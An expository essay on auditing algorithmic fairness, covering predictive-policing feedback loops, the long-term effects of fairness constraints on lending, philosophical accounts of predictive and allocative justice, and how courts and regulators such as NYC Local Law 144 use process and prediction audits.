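Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the records the department feeds into the software, without changing the software itself. The more often officers visit a district, the larger the share of their discoveries there the department discards. With 60 patrols in North and 40 in South, it would keep 40% of North's new records and 60% of South's, which is 24 from each. North's share of the records then falls to 57% after one month, 55% after two and 54% after three. In simulations of this remedy with PredPol, a commercial policing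 program, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio. The remedy depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they record minor offences more readily in North, discarding records by patrol frequency won't correct for that.

### Loans that lower credit scores

A designer might try to stop a model from perpetuating a gap by imposing a fairness constraint on its decisions, but the constraint affects later records too. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a bank that lends according to credit scores. In their simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repaying and falls by 150 after defaulting, while a refusal leaves it unchanged. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change from a loan is

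75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

which is positive when ρ is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at ρ = 0.8. Left to itself, it stops lending well before loans begin to harm borrowers on average.

Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. Their expected changes in score are +52.5, +18.75 and −60 points respectively. The bank lends to the most reliable applicants first.

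| Loans to the group | Average change in score across all 100 |
|---|---|
| 20 (unconstrained bank) | +10.5 |
| 50 | +16.1 |
| 80 | −1.9 |

If the disadvantaged group is a small minority, demographic parity will give it a lending rate close to the one that suits the majority. A common rate of 50% would help the group more than the bank would without the constraint, but a rate of 80% would lower the group's average score because so many of the additional borrowers would default.

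Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone, and parity did not lower their average. Equal opportunity, which requires equal lending rates among people who would repay, did not lower it in either case. In other settings, however, equal opportunity causes harm where demographic parity helps, and it can lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint.

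The results also depend on whether the scores are accurate. If the bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, it lends the group too little, and a constraint that raises lending is less likely to go too far. An auditor who finds this error therefore has a reason to expect the constraint to help.

### Loans that benefit both sides

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, identify conditions under which a fairer lending policy is also better for the bank. They give fairness a weight from 0 to 1 in the bank's objective and measure unfairness by the refusal rate of the group refused more often. They then let the loans change people's scores and apply the same policy a second time.

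In a simulation with similar credit data, repayment again added 75 points and default subtracted 150, and the bank lost five times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. For every weight below about 0.19, some higher weight did at least as well on both the bank's losses and the refusal rate in the second round, and better on at least one. At a weight of 0.19, the score Black applicants needed fell from about 655 to 580, while the score white applicants needed did not change.

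The bank can gain because an applicant at its break-even point costs it nothing on average. If that person repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they default, the bank refuses them next time and loses nothing more. For a bank that counts only the loans it makes, lowering the threshold slightly therefore increases later profit whenever repayment raises scores. The advantage can disappear if the constraint also makes the bank refuse more people in the other group. When Valdrighi and colleagues equalised the two refusal rates instead, the bank raised its threshold for white applicants, who made up 88% of the population. Its later losses were then lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

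Their simulation is also more favorable to lending than the earlier one, because it subtracts 50 points from the score of anyone the bank refuses. With that penalty, a loan is better for an applicant's score than a refusal if the chance of repayment is above 44%, compared with 67% if refusal has no effect. Neither study followed real borrowers after a change of policy, so both show what would happen under assumed score changes.

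Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy can improve because people's circumstances get worse. In one simulation, scores fell after a default and never rose. Small fairness weights led the bank to lend to more Black applicants who were likely to default. Many defaulted, their scores dropped, and the bank then correctly refused them. Its later decisions became more accurate while Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell. An auditor who compared only the error rates would have counted this as an improvement.

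Over many rounds, the effect of a fairness constraint depends heavily on how people respond to being accepted. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a "leg-up" effect, in which acceptance gives people resources that help them become or stay qualified, from a "lack of motivation" effect, in which it makes them try less hard. The same constraint can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on which effect is stronger and on whether equally qualified people in different groups have different features. *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) shows that demographic parity can prevent an equality that unconstrained selection would have reached, but that under other conditions it brings about equality and improves every group.

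### Induced impact and repeated audits

Tang and colleagues put such questions in a third category, "fairness with respect to induced impact". At the music school, an auditor would compare the later careers of refused and admitted applicants, and ask how admissions affect the share of violinists from each ethnic group.

They give two reasons for separating this inquiry from the others. First, a refusal may affect things that nobody records, such as a family's finances or a younger sister's ambitions, and a process audit covers only the variables in the existing data. Second, a career depends on the applicant, other employers and public policy as well as on the model, which is all that a prediction audit covers. If the same group has trouble getting both loans and school places, investing in its education may do more than correcting each lender's and each school's model separately.

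Tang and colleagues arrange the three inquiries in a closed loop, where the study of induced impact follows the process audit and the prediction audit. The decisions then produce new data, and a second process audit of those data tests whether the earlier intervention worked. At the school, the auditor could compare admissions before and after the new model, then follow admitted and refused applicants for several years.

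Repeating an audit is useful only if each round brings in evidence that the decisions did not select. In the policing example, if the auditor checked the forecasts against police records every month, the forecasts would pass every month. A change between rounds may also be caused by something other than the decisions. Liu and colleagues study a single step partly because, over longer periods, changes in the wider economy might matter more than the bank's choices.

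### What correcting predictions can repair

Tang and colleagues say there is no guarantee that correcting a prediction will "somehow magically eliminate data bias". Lam's reason is that correcting the decision doesn't directly change whatever caused the disparity before it. If a group has lower incomes because of past discrimination, approving more of its loan applications does not remove that cause, and the loans may have a weak effect on later outcomes.

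The claim is right that correction is not enough by itself, and the falling credit scores are a clear example. But correcting predictions can sometimes repair the process. In the policing example, the decision about where to patrol keeps the records unequal. Sending 50 patrols to each district would reduce North's share of all records to 55% after one month and 53% after two, and the new records would be accurate from the start. Lending can also repair part of the process if it raises borrowers' later chances of repaying.

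The effect of demographic parity on later data depends on what Y records. If Y is admission and the school follows its model, a model that satisfies demographic parity removes the gap from next year's Y. Girls may still arrive with two years fewer lessons than boys, but an auditor who looks only at admission rates will no longer see any sign of it. If Y is graduation, equal admission rates may leave a gap, or create one, unless the school also teaches the new students what they missed. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) therefore proposes limiting the difference between the groups' average scores, which constrains the condition of the population as well as who gets selected.

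*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models how disparities can develop between groups that begin equal and face fair, merit-based selection for scarce places. Competition for those places magnifies small leads, and parents pass their advantages on to their children. If belonging to the leading group brings further advantages, such as useful contacts, the gap quickly becomes persistent. As a remedy, the paper suggests creating more college places and widening access to education, which adjusting predictions cannot do.

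## What kind of wrong each audit detects

Two people can accept every figure in an audit and still disagree about who was wronged, if anyone. Suppose they agree that the music school admits fewer women than men, that its model repeats part of the gap, and that girls arrive with fewer years of lessons. One may object to the model's errors about women, while the other may care more that the school penalizes applicants for having received a poor musical education. Philosophers have defended both positions and several others, and the choice among them determines whether an auditor should examine the process, the predictions or something else.

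### Biased estimates and unjust allocations

Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues that the search for a single criterion of algorithmic fairness conflates two problems. A decision system first estimates something, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and then uses the estimate to decide who gets what. Estimates are meant to be accurate and decisions are meant to allocate well, so it makes no sense to call a decision accurate. According to Beigang, moral terms divide in the same way. An estimate can be biased, meaning that it errs systematically about a group, while a decision can violate a principle for distributing a good. If this is right, estimates and decisions need separate tests.

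*Predictive fairness* means that the estimate is unbiased when compared with the facts. *Allocative fairness* concerns the decision. For each good, someone specifies which characteristics must correlate with receiving it and which must not, then checks whether the decision rule would meet these requirements if every estimate were perfectly accurate. This assumption keeps estimation errors from counting against the rule.

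Beigang's first example has eight people with a criminal past. Two white people and two non-white people among them will offend again. A model that uses only where they live gives a score of 0.2 to people in one neighbourhood and 0.8 to people in the other. The authorities closely monitor anyone who scores above 0.7.

| | Scores of white people | Scores of non-white people |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
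| Will not offend | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

Among people who will not offend, the average score is 0.2 for white people and 0.5 for non-white people, so the estimates are biased by the standard of equalized odds. If monitoring should go to people who will offend, the decision rule is fair, because with perfect estimates it would select exactly the four people who will. Beigang concludes that the authorities need a better model but should keep the rule.

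In the other example, a university admits applicants whose estimated chance of success is above 0.7. The model gives 0.8 to anyone with an A or B from school and 0.4 to everyone else. Two of the four applicants without dyslexia have such grades, as does one of the four with dyslexia. These three would succeed and the other five would not, so the scores satisfy equalized odds. But if dyslexia should make no difference to an applicant's chance of admission, the admission rule is unfair, and would be even with perfect estimates. Beigang suggests a separate threshold for dyslexic applicants.

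That remedy would not help the three rejected dyslexic applicants. They all score 0.4, so a lower threshold would admit them, but by stipulation they would all fail. To help them, the university would have to ask why its dyslexic students fail and perhaps change how it teaches or examines them. Asking why they fail would be a process audit of success at the university, which neither of Beigang's tests includes.

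The distinction explains some puzzles. Hardt et al., for example, object to demographic parity because it can rule out a perfect predictor. Beigang replies that parity ignores actual outcomes and so is not a sensible test of predictions, though it may be the right rule for allocating certain goods.

Beigang also answers an objection that Gölz and co-authors raise against equalized odds. Suppose two groups each contain two students who would repay a loan, and one student in each group gets a loan. The borrower in the first group then leaves for another university, so one student remains in that group and two in the second. With two loans available, the only way to give both groups the same lending rate, short of drawing lots, is to lend to nobody. It would be absurd to take away the other borrower's loan for that reason. Beigang replies that the absurdity arises only if equalized odds governs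 the loans, since a student's departure does not affect whether the repayment estimates were biased.

Some philosophers evaluate beliefs with the tools of decision theory, which may blur the line between estimates and decisions. Beigang replies that we don't choose our beliefs and that forming one doesn't distribute any goods. A more serious difficulty is that an auditor needs facts to judge the estimates against. The first example stipulates who will offend, but a real auditor has arrest records. Beigang concedes in a note that talk of bias presupposes a truth we have access to, but doesn't pursue the point. If the arrest records have label bias, a model can pass the test and still be biased about conduct, so a finding of predictive fairness is only as reliable as the audit of the process that produced the labels.

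### Worse predictions as an injustice in themselves

Beigang leaves open which technical notion of bias to use. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that the answer should depend on who is already disadvantaged. They start from the empirical claim that advantaged people are the default for cameras, censuses, medical research and computer vision, which therefore work less well for everyone else, and that these poorer representations help keep disadvantaged groups disadvantaged. Model builders therefore have reason both to make up for past neglect and to avoid adding to it, and each reason supports giving priority to the model's performance for disadvantaged groups.

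They conclude that a model is *predictively just* only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. Suppose a model classifies 90% of men and 75% of women correctly, but its designers could have achieved 88% and 84%. Women would gain 9 points and men would lose 2, so the model is unjust. If the only alternative were 60% of men and 77% of women, the original would meet the condition despite its 15-point gap, because women would gain only 2 points and men would lose 30. The principle therefore allows unequal performance, and someone has to judge when a decline is disproportionate.

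Lazar and Stone also care about why a model falls short. For them, exam-monitoring software that works worse for darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal, is more serious than a shortfall with an innocent statistical cause. They also think it is worse for a state or a large company to endorse an unjust model than for a small contractor to do so. But their criticism applies to the model itself, whatever its later effects.

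One objection to this last claim is that predictions have no moral standing apart from their use. How well a model performs depends on which errors matter, and that depends on the decision, so officials who justify the decision by the prediction are reasoning in a circle. Lazar and Stone suggest testing performance across a range of reasonable thresholds and letting whoever has the authority choose among them. This works well for COMPAS, where Wang and Russakovsky found that false positive rates differed widely between racial groups at every realistic threshold. It works badly for the company whose records gave every man a score of 0.51 and every woman 0.49. A threshold of 0.48 accepts everyone, 0.50 accepts only the men, and 0.52 accepts nobody, so the result depends entirely on the choice of threshold.

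Another objection is that unequal performance is not always unjust. Lazar and Stone discuss an idealised case by the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which a statistical artefact fully explains why a model does worse for one group. They agree that nobody in the case suffers an injustice, but point out that it involves no background injustice and no stakes for anyone. They deny that the same conclusion holds in a society with both.

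Performance also has to be measured against some record of correct decisions, and that record can be wrong. In the example from two sections ago, a firm's reviewers overlooked 200 qualified women, and a model copied their decisions exactly. Measured against the firm's records, the model performs perfectly for both sexes. Lazar and Stone say that training on an unjust past makes a shortfall in performance worse, but measuring against these records reveals no shortfall.

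### Compounding an earlier injustice

Inaccurate records harmed the women at that firm. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) is more concerned with people whom the records describe accurately. Mitchell and colleagues call the bias in such data societal bias. A child from an underfunded school may really have fewer skills, and a more accurate test will only confirm it.

An employer or insurer that uses such facts did not commit the original injustice, but it does choose how to respond. Hellman argues that if it takes the injustice or its immediate effects as a reason for acting, and its action makes the victim worse off, it shares responsibility for the added harm. She calls this *compounding injustice* and holds that the fact that an action would do this is a moral reason against it.

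Hellman's clearest case is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abuse raises her risk of dying, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge her more, and she will lose money as well as her safety. Suppose 50 of an insurer's 1,000 customers are in Amy's position, and an accurate premium would be $500 for them and $300 for everyone else. Charging everyone $310 would cover the cost. But a rival could then offer the other 950 customers $300, leaving the insurer with 50 customers who each cost it $190 more than they pay. Hellman therefore thinks a law binding all insurers may be necessary.

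In Hellman's other cases, the decision is further removed from the original wrong. Aliyah lacks skills because the state underfunded her school, and an employer rejects her for lacking them. Darnell earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him. A lender that knows about such discrimination stops using income and has a machine-learning system find other predictors of repayment. The system selects credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination has probably damaged all of these too. Hellman warns that a search for new predictors will often turn up more effects of the same injustice unless someone directs it to avoid them.

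The duty to avoid compounding injustice has limits. Nobody has to stay with an abusive partner because the partner was abused as a child, though Hellman thinks the partner's history still has some moral weight. An employer may have good reasons to prefer skilled applicants, and the duty may help only those who fall just short. The duty can apply even when the decision-maker is unsure whether injustice caused a disadvantage, but it is then a weaker reason. Hellman leaves open whether we should also avoid compounding plain misfortune, such as growing up among relatives who commit crimes.

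Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that other moral concerns explain the appeal of these cases. Amy is already badly off through no fault of her own, and we should hesitate to burden people in that position, whatever the cause. An insurer that profits from abuse statistics may also seem to accept abuse as a fact of life. Eidelson argues that without these concerns, there would be nothing to condemn in these cases.

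Eidelson imagines a state that grants prisoners early release on the basis of a personality test. One prisoner fails because child abuse made him more prone to violence. The test measures an aspect of personality that would predict violence even in a world without child abuse, and the state cares only about the risk. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner the same as it owes others who are equally badly off, equally dangerous and equally responsible for their circumstances. But Hellman's principle gives the state a reason to discount the result because the trait came from child abuse.

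Eidelson reports Hellman's reply that the wrong exists apart from anything the action expresses, and that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. The objection is strongest against the case of Aliyah, whose employer would want the same skills in a just society, and weaker against the case of Amy, whose insurer bases its decision on the abuse itself. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, also finds the idea intuitively appealing but argues that Hellman's formulation needs several changes.

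Eidelson's own concern is *patterned inequality*, in which advantages follow visible identities such as race. When race correlates with skill, employers use it as a proxy. Members of the disadvantaged group who expect this have less reason to acquire skills, which confirms the stereotype. Segregation concentrates the damage, because neighbours and relatives who are also poor can offer less help. Stigma also makes outsiders less sympathetic. Selecting the best candidates would reproduce the pattern even if employers made no mistakes. On this view, interventions should be judged by whether they work, regardless of how the pattern arose. In some of Liu and colleagues' simulations, easier loans lowered average credit scores. If easier loans left many Black borrowers bankrupt, Eidelson's argument could favour the stricter lender.

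### Two systems that send police to the same district

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, begin with two ways of directing the police that seem morally different, although most theories of fairness treat them alike. The earlier policing example assumed equal crime in the two districts. Suppose instead that decades of segregation and neglect have made violent crime three times as common in North, where most residents belong to a minority. One system forecasts from past records that 75% of violent crimes will happen in North, and sends 75 of every 100 patrols there. The other uses cameras spaced evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches the nearby footage for suspects and sends officers to the area. Because three-quarters of the crimes happen in North, 75 of every 100 patrols go there too.

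Under either system, innocent residents of North run a greater risk that officers will stop them, search them or even shoot them. Yet the forecast seems less fair to Loi and colleagues than the cameras. (They set privacy aside, and grant that cameras may be more troubling in that respect.)

They argue that statistical criteria cannot explain the difference, because both systems produce more false alarms in North. The forecast may produce more than the cameras do, especially if North was over-policed in the past. But the police could demand stronger evidence before acting on a forecast, until the two systems had equal error rates, and the forecast would still seem less fair.

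Both systems also get the same result under causal criteria. If North had been a white district, it would probably have escaped the neglect, had less crime and received fewer patrols from either system. Loi and colleagues add that these criteria require an auditor to change a person's race while holding everything else fixed, which they consider impossible for the reasons Hu and Kohler-Hausmann gave.

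Hellman's principle doesn't distinguish between the systems either. Both respond to crime that injustice helped to cause, and both add the burdens of policing to the ones residents already bear. Hellman could reply that the police have different reasons for acting in the two cases, but a record of last year's crimes seems no more closely connected to the original segregation than a crime committed tonight. An appeal to Lazar and Stone fails more simply, because both systems operate in the same unjust society.

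With the cameras, police are sent only if a crime occurs, whereas with the forecast they patrol whether or not one does. This difference may not make the cameras better, because officers are also posted at protests and busy transport hubs whether or not a crime occurs, and Loi and colleagues consider those postings reasonable.

They say this is because the two kinds of evidence depend on injustice in different ways. Evidence E about an outcome O passes their *counterfactual independence* test if E would still be informative about O in a similar world without the relevant injustice. An auditor first identifies the mechanism that links E to O. The evidence passes if that mechanism is not part of a structural injustice. Otherwise, the auditor imagines a world without that injustice and considers whether the link would remain. When evidence fails the test, officials should be more cautious about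 using it to punish or restrict people.

Redlining and segregation in North led to disinvestment, poor schools, few jobs and concentrated poverty, which led to crime. Suppose that without that history, violent crime would be equally common in both districts. Past records would then not help predict which district the next crime will happen in, so they fail the test. Footage of an assault in North would still be good evidence that the assault happened, because that link depends on how cameras work. There would be fewer assaults to film, but that does not affect the test.

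### Stations, bars and supportive uses

Crime records don't always fail the audit. Even in a just city, thieves would work in busy stations, where crowds are distracted and strangers go unnoticed, and fights would break out in entertainment districts, where people drink and stay out late. By the same reasoning, Loi and colleagues accept a forecast based on a series of break-ins on one block over several nights. The result therefore depends on why crime clusters in a place, so one forecast can pass and another fail even if the same software made both.

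Cases where injustice explains only part of the difference are harder. Suppose a station district has 80% of a city's thefts and a quieter district has 20%, but in a just city the split would be 65% to 35%. The records would still be informative, so they pass the test. Yet half of the station district's excess over an even split comes from injustice (15 of 30 percentage points). Under a yes-or-no test, the police may use the full 80%. Allocating patrols according to the 65% would better fit the idea behind the test, but no one can get that figure from the records.

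The main objection to the test as a whole is that nobody has observed a just society. Loi and colleagues reply that we need only reasonable confidence about what would happen in one. Eyewitnesses would surely still report what they saw, while an American ZIP code would probably stop predicting who repays a loan. The reply is convincing for these examples but less so for criminal history, which matters more in practice because tools such as COMPAS use it. Loi and colleagues suggest that a criminal record might not predict further crime in a just society, because poverty and discriminatory policing help produce the connection. Eidelson writes that the connection would "surely" exist without any earlier injustice. Neither offers evidence that would settle the matter, and the available criminal records come from the actual world.

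Eidelson's personality test passes because the trait would predict violence even in a world without abuse, so Loi and colleagues have no special objection to a case that Hellman would count as compounding. They draw a similar distinction in medicine. Suppose a drug works less well in patients with type 2 diabetes, which poor food and living conditions have made more common in some communities. Diabetes passes as a reason to expect less benefit because its biological effect would exist in any society. Now suppose that treatment fails more often among patients with unstable housing because they miss appointments or cannot store the medicine. Unstable housing does not pass because it would no longer predict failure in a fairer society. Refusing treatment would compound injustice in both cases, but only the patients with unstable housing would do as well as anyone else if the hospital provided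 transport and help with housing.

Because of this difference in remedies, Loi and colleagues see a failed test as a reason against using the evidence punitively but an additional reason to use it supportively. If injustice has raised a community's risk of diabetes, a hospital has more reason to offer prevention there. A city should hesitate to use North's crime records to justify sending more patrols there, but it can use the same records to decide where to put street lights or fund community mediation. Evidence that passes the test does not favour punishment over support. For example, a blood alcohol reading can justify suspending a driver's licence or offering the driver counselling.

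The approach helps less when one act is both a burden and a benefit. A patrol may protect one resident of North and search another without cause. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that officers can act as helpful neighbours or as an outside force, and that people who see them as neighbours will object less to the forecast. The same records can therefore count for or against a patrol, depending on how its officers behave, which the city may not know in advance.

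Renée Jorgensen reaches some of the same conclusions by arguing that people have a right to know which variables the authorities will use as predictors, and to be able to avoid them. This right rules out treating signs of distributive injustice as evidence of law-breaking. It also rules out using characteristics people did not choose, which is where she differs from Loi and colleagues. They imagine a tool that predicts reoffending from stress hormones and heart rate, as signs of an impulsive temperament, and think many people would find it less troubling than one based on income and postcode. Jorgensen would object to it because nobody chooses their hormone levels.

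### Institutions instead of algorithms

All of these approaches assess a prediction, the evidence behind it or a decision based on it. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that fairness belongs to the whole arrangement that determines what happens to people, including the organisation, its staff, its rules for appeals and the society around it. An algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to those results. On this view, calling the algorithm itself fair or unfair applies the word to the wrong kind of thing, and if a fairness claim is about the whole arrangement, studying the algorithm cannot establish it.

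One of Narayanan's examples comes from Kentucky, where judges began to use a risk assessment and white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within the same county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. But judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in mixed urban areas. Suppose release rates rose by 20 percentage points in rural counties and 5 in urban ones, and that 80% of white defendants but only 20% of Black defendants were in rural counties. The average rise would be 17 points for white defendants and 8 for Black defendants. An auditor who examined only the scores would not discover this disparity.

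Narayanan also objects that comparing groups leaves out wrongs done to everyone. If ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, one could still ask whether a state should lock people up for crimes they have not committed. Some hiring tools score applicants on video interviews or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that these tools have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has allowed an independent audit of whether its tool predicts job performance. Reporters found that adding glasses or a bookshelf to the picture greatly raised a candidate's score on one video tool. A tool that scored people at random might treat every group alike, but Narayanan thinks it would still demean the applicants who had to perform for it. Employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs, so poorer people bear more of this burden, and comparing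 groups within a single system will not show that.

But a faulty algorithm can itself make an institution unfair, as with the hospital tool that predicted cost instead of need. Narayanan concedes that some problems arise this way. Amazon, for example, scrapped a résumé screener that was biased by gender. He also still considers error rates useful as diagnostics, though not as constraints to satisfy. Given these concessions, the charge of a category error applies to people who treat a passed test as proof of fairness, not to testing itself.

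Lazar and Stone resist the argument for a different reason. They worry that engineers who adjust a model to bring about their own idea of a just society will bypass democratic decisions, so they want engineers to be responsible for the quality of predictions and leave the rest to people with proper authority. Narayanan shares the worry about democracy. In 2016, white residents in the areas a news investigation studied were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. He argues that how far a company should go to offset a history of segregation is a question for public debate, and that no formal definition of fairness can answer it.

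A bad result in a prediction audit is therefore a reason to investigate, but a good result does not rule out unfairness. A process audit comes closer to what Narayanan wants, because it can examine what judges or committees did. In Kentucky, an auditor who compared release decisions by county would have found the cause of the gap. But a process audit that only measures a difference between groups can also miss unfairness. If the music school admitted applicants by a balloon game at which men and women did equally well, the auditor would find no effect of sex on admission. The auditor would have to ask whether the game had anything to do with playing the violin, and whether a rejected applicant could appeal, to find fault with it.

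### Process, predictions or neither

The process is decisive for Hellman and for Loi and colleagues, but they need to know different things about it. Hellman needs to know how a person came to have a trait, such as Aliyah's lack of skills, while Loi and colleagues need to know why the trait predicts the outcome. Both questions require the history of the features, not just the recorded outcome, so a process audit that examines only a committee's last decision would answer neither.

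Lazar and Stone treat a model's predictions as decisive. They criticise its poor performance itself, although they think the history behind it affects how serious the injustice is. Beigang also treats predictions as decisive for one of his two problems. His other problem concerns the decision rule, which an auditor can assess without knowing how the records arose, unless the principle for distributing the good refers to the records' history.

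Neither audit is decisive for Eidelson or Narayanan. Eidelson would judge a selection practice by how it affects the position of groups in society, which is close to what Tang and colleagues call induced impact. Narayanan would judge the institution and use both audits as evidence about it.

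## Which audit a policy question requires

Courts and regulators usually have to make a specific decision, such as whether to order compensation or let a firm use a product, and seldom have to settle what fairness is in general. An audit helps them only if it bears on that decision. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, imagines an audit that may not. A university predicts applicants' grades from their school marks, test results and demographic information, and admits those above a cutoff. It sets a lower cutoff for minority students because they have long been underrepresented there. When a white applicant complains, an auditor concludes that the algorithm is biased because it treats applicants with the same predicted grades differently.

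Suppose the cutoff is 3.3 for white applicants and 3.0 for minority applicants, and John, who is white, has a predicted average of 3.2. The auditor can tell from the cutoffs that the university refused him because of his race, and an American court would almost certainly side with him today. But a policymaker who wants to reduce racial inequality learns very little from this audit, because the auditor has not investigated why minority applicants have lower predicted grades, whether the predictions are equally accurate for both groups, or how much a place improves each student's prospects. If the university then used 3.3 for everyone, it would pass the same audit but admit fewer minority students.

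Kasy argues that most definitions of fairness measure how far a decision-maker departs from its own goal, such as profit. Suppose a firm wants to hire productive people and misjudges 2% of its applicants. If productive women and productive men each make up a quarter of the applicants, the firm can overlook at most 8% of either group, so the two rates differ by at most 8 points. A firm that is good at pursuing profit will therefore come close to meeting such a definition, whatever happens to the people it rejects. Kasy would instead measure how decisions affect people's welfare, giving more weight to those who are worse off. Bias still matters on this view because it is one cause of inequality and a possible place to intervene.

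### Whether an institution discriminated

If a rejected applicant asks a court for a remedy, the court needs a process audit, because the claim concerns what the institution did. Tang and colleagues call the aim of such a remedy corrective. It involves a wrongdoer and a victim, and the remedy should return the victim to the position they held before the wrong. Most research on algorithmic fairness has a distributive aim, such as sharing out this year's places among this year's applicants. A model can do that well without helping a woman the committee wrongly refused five years ago.

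In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, both sides presented process audits in court. The plaintiffs, a group opposed to racial preferences, claimed among other things that Harvard held Asian American applicants to a higher standard than white ones. At the 2018 trial, the economist Peter Arcidiacono testified for the plaintiffs and the economist David Card for Harvard. Both had analysed several years of admissions and fitted models that predicted who got in. They used the models to estimate how much an applicant's race changed Harvard's decision when the rest of the file stayed the same, so they were auditing the decision process rather than the predictions.

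Arcidiacono and Card disagreed about whether to control for the personal rating, which Harvard's staff gave each applicant for qualities such as kindness and courage. On average, staff rated Asian Americans lower than white applicants. Arcidiacono left the rating out of his preferred model because he thought race influenced it, and he found a penalty against Asian Americans. Card included it because he thought it captured information about applicants that grades and test scores miss, and he found no statistically significant effect. Arcidiacono also excluded recruited athletes, children of alumni and a few other favoured categories, who made up about 5% of applicants but around 30% of those admitted. Card included them.

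An invented example shows why the personal rating mattered so much. Take 100 Asian American and 100 white applicants with equally good grades and activities. Readers give a high personal rating to 30 of the Asian Americans and 50 of the white applicants, and the university admits 20% of those with a high rating and 4% of the others, regardless of race. It therefore admits 8.8% of the Asian Americans and 12% of the white applicants. A model that omits the rating shows this gap of 3.2 percentage points, which disappears when the rating is included.

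The court cannot tell from either model which result to use. Including the rating hides discrimination if readers gave Asian American applicants lower ratings for equally good essays and letters, but leaving it out wrongly attributes discrimination to Harvard's readers if the ratings tracked real differences in the files. An auditor would have to examine the ratings themselves, for example by having readers score the same files with signs of race removed. Even then, differences in the files might reflect earlier bias, since the trial judge observed that teachers and school counsellors also seemed to write less favourable recommendations for Asian American applicants.

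A trial judge ruled for Harvard in 2019, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 because the university openly considered race in admissions. The Court did not decide which side's economist had the better model.

The Supreme Court will soon consider what evidence a claim of intentional discrimination needs. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, describes a dispute over four selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The district began considering poverty at applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American students fell. Lower courts dismissed a lawsuit by parents because Asian Americans were still not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. Suppose Asian Americans make up 30% of applicants and their share of places falls from 50% to 35%. They would still be overrepresented relative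 to applicants, despite a drop of 15 percentage points. Neither comparison shows why the district changed its policy, which a claim of intentional discrimination has to establish.

Proof that an institution wronged a group may also leave open whom it should compensate. The firm whose reviewers overlooked 200 qualified women refused 700 women in all. The overall figures do not identify the 200, and a woman picked at random from the 700 has a 29% chance of having been qualified. The firm could still reconsider all 700 applications, or a court could divide compensation among the women.

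A prediction audit would not help with any of this. A model that perfectly reproduced Harvard's decisions would satisfy equalized odds whichever economist was right. And if a vendor's model treats women unfairly, that does not prove that the managers who made hiring decisions before it treated them unfairly too.

### Whether an employer may use a tool

An employer that wants to start using a screening tool needs a prediction audit, because the tool will affect applicants regardless of how its training records were produced. A process audit cannot replace it, because a model trained on managers' decisions can select only men even if those managers hired men and women almost evenly for years, as in Plecko and Bareinboim's hiring example. The two audits must agree about an ideal score that uses everything on file, but only under causal assumptions that few employers could verify.

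New York City's Local Law 144 is a rule of this kind. Since July 2023, employers in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year, as Facchini (2026) explains in *Auditing a Moving Target*. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, or scores above the median, and divides it by the highest group's share. The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. It selects half of each sex and half of each race, so only the combined categories show that white women and Black men have a ratio of 0.67.

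The rule requires employers to publish a summary of these ratios but does not set a minimum ratio. It also does not require employers to show that the tool can identify good employees or to examine how the training records were created. Compliance is also uncertain. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 criticised its enforcement.

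A disparate-impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act requires more than a comparison of rates. The claimant first shows that a practice harms one group more than others. The employer can reply that the practice serves a business need. The claimant then wins only by showing that the employer could have met that need with a less discriminatory alternative. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, point out that this last step is hard when the practice is a large AI model. Claimants rarely have the money or data to train an alternative model, and developers treat their models and data as trade secrets.

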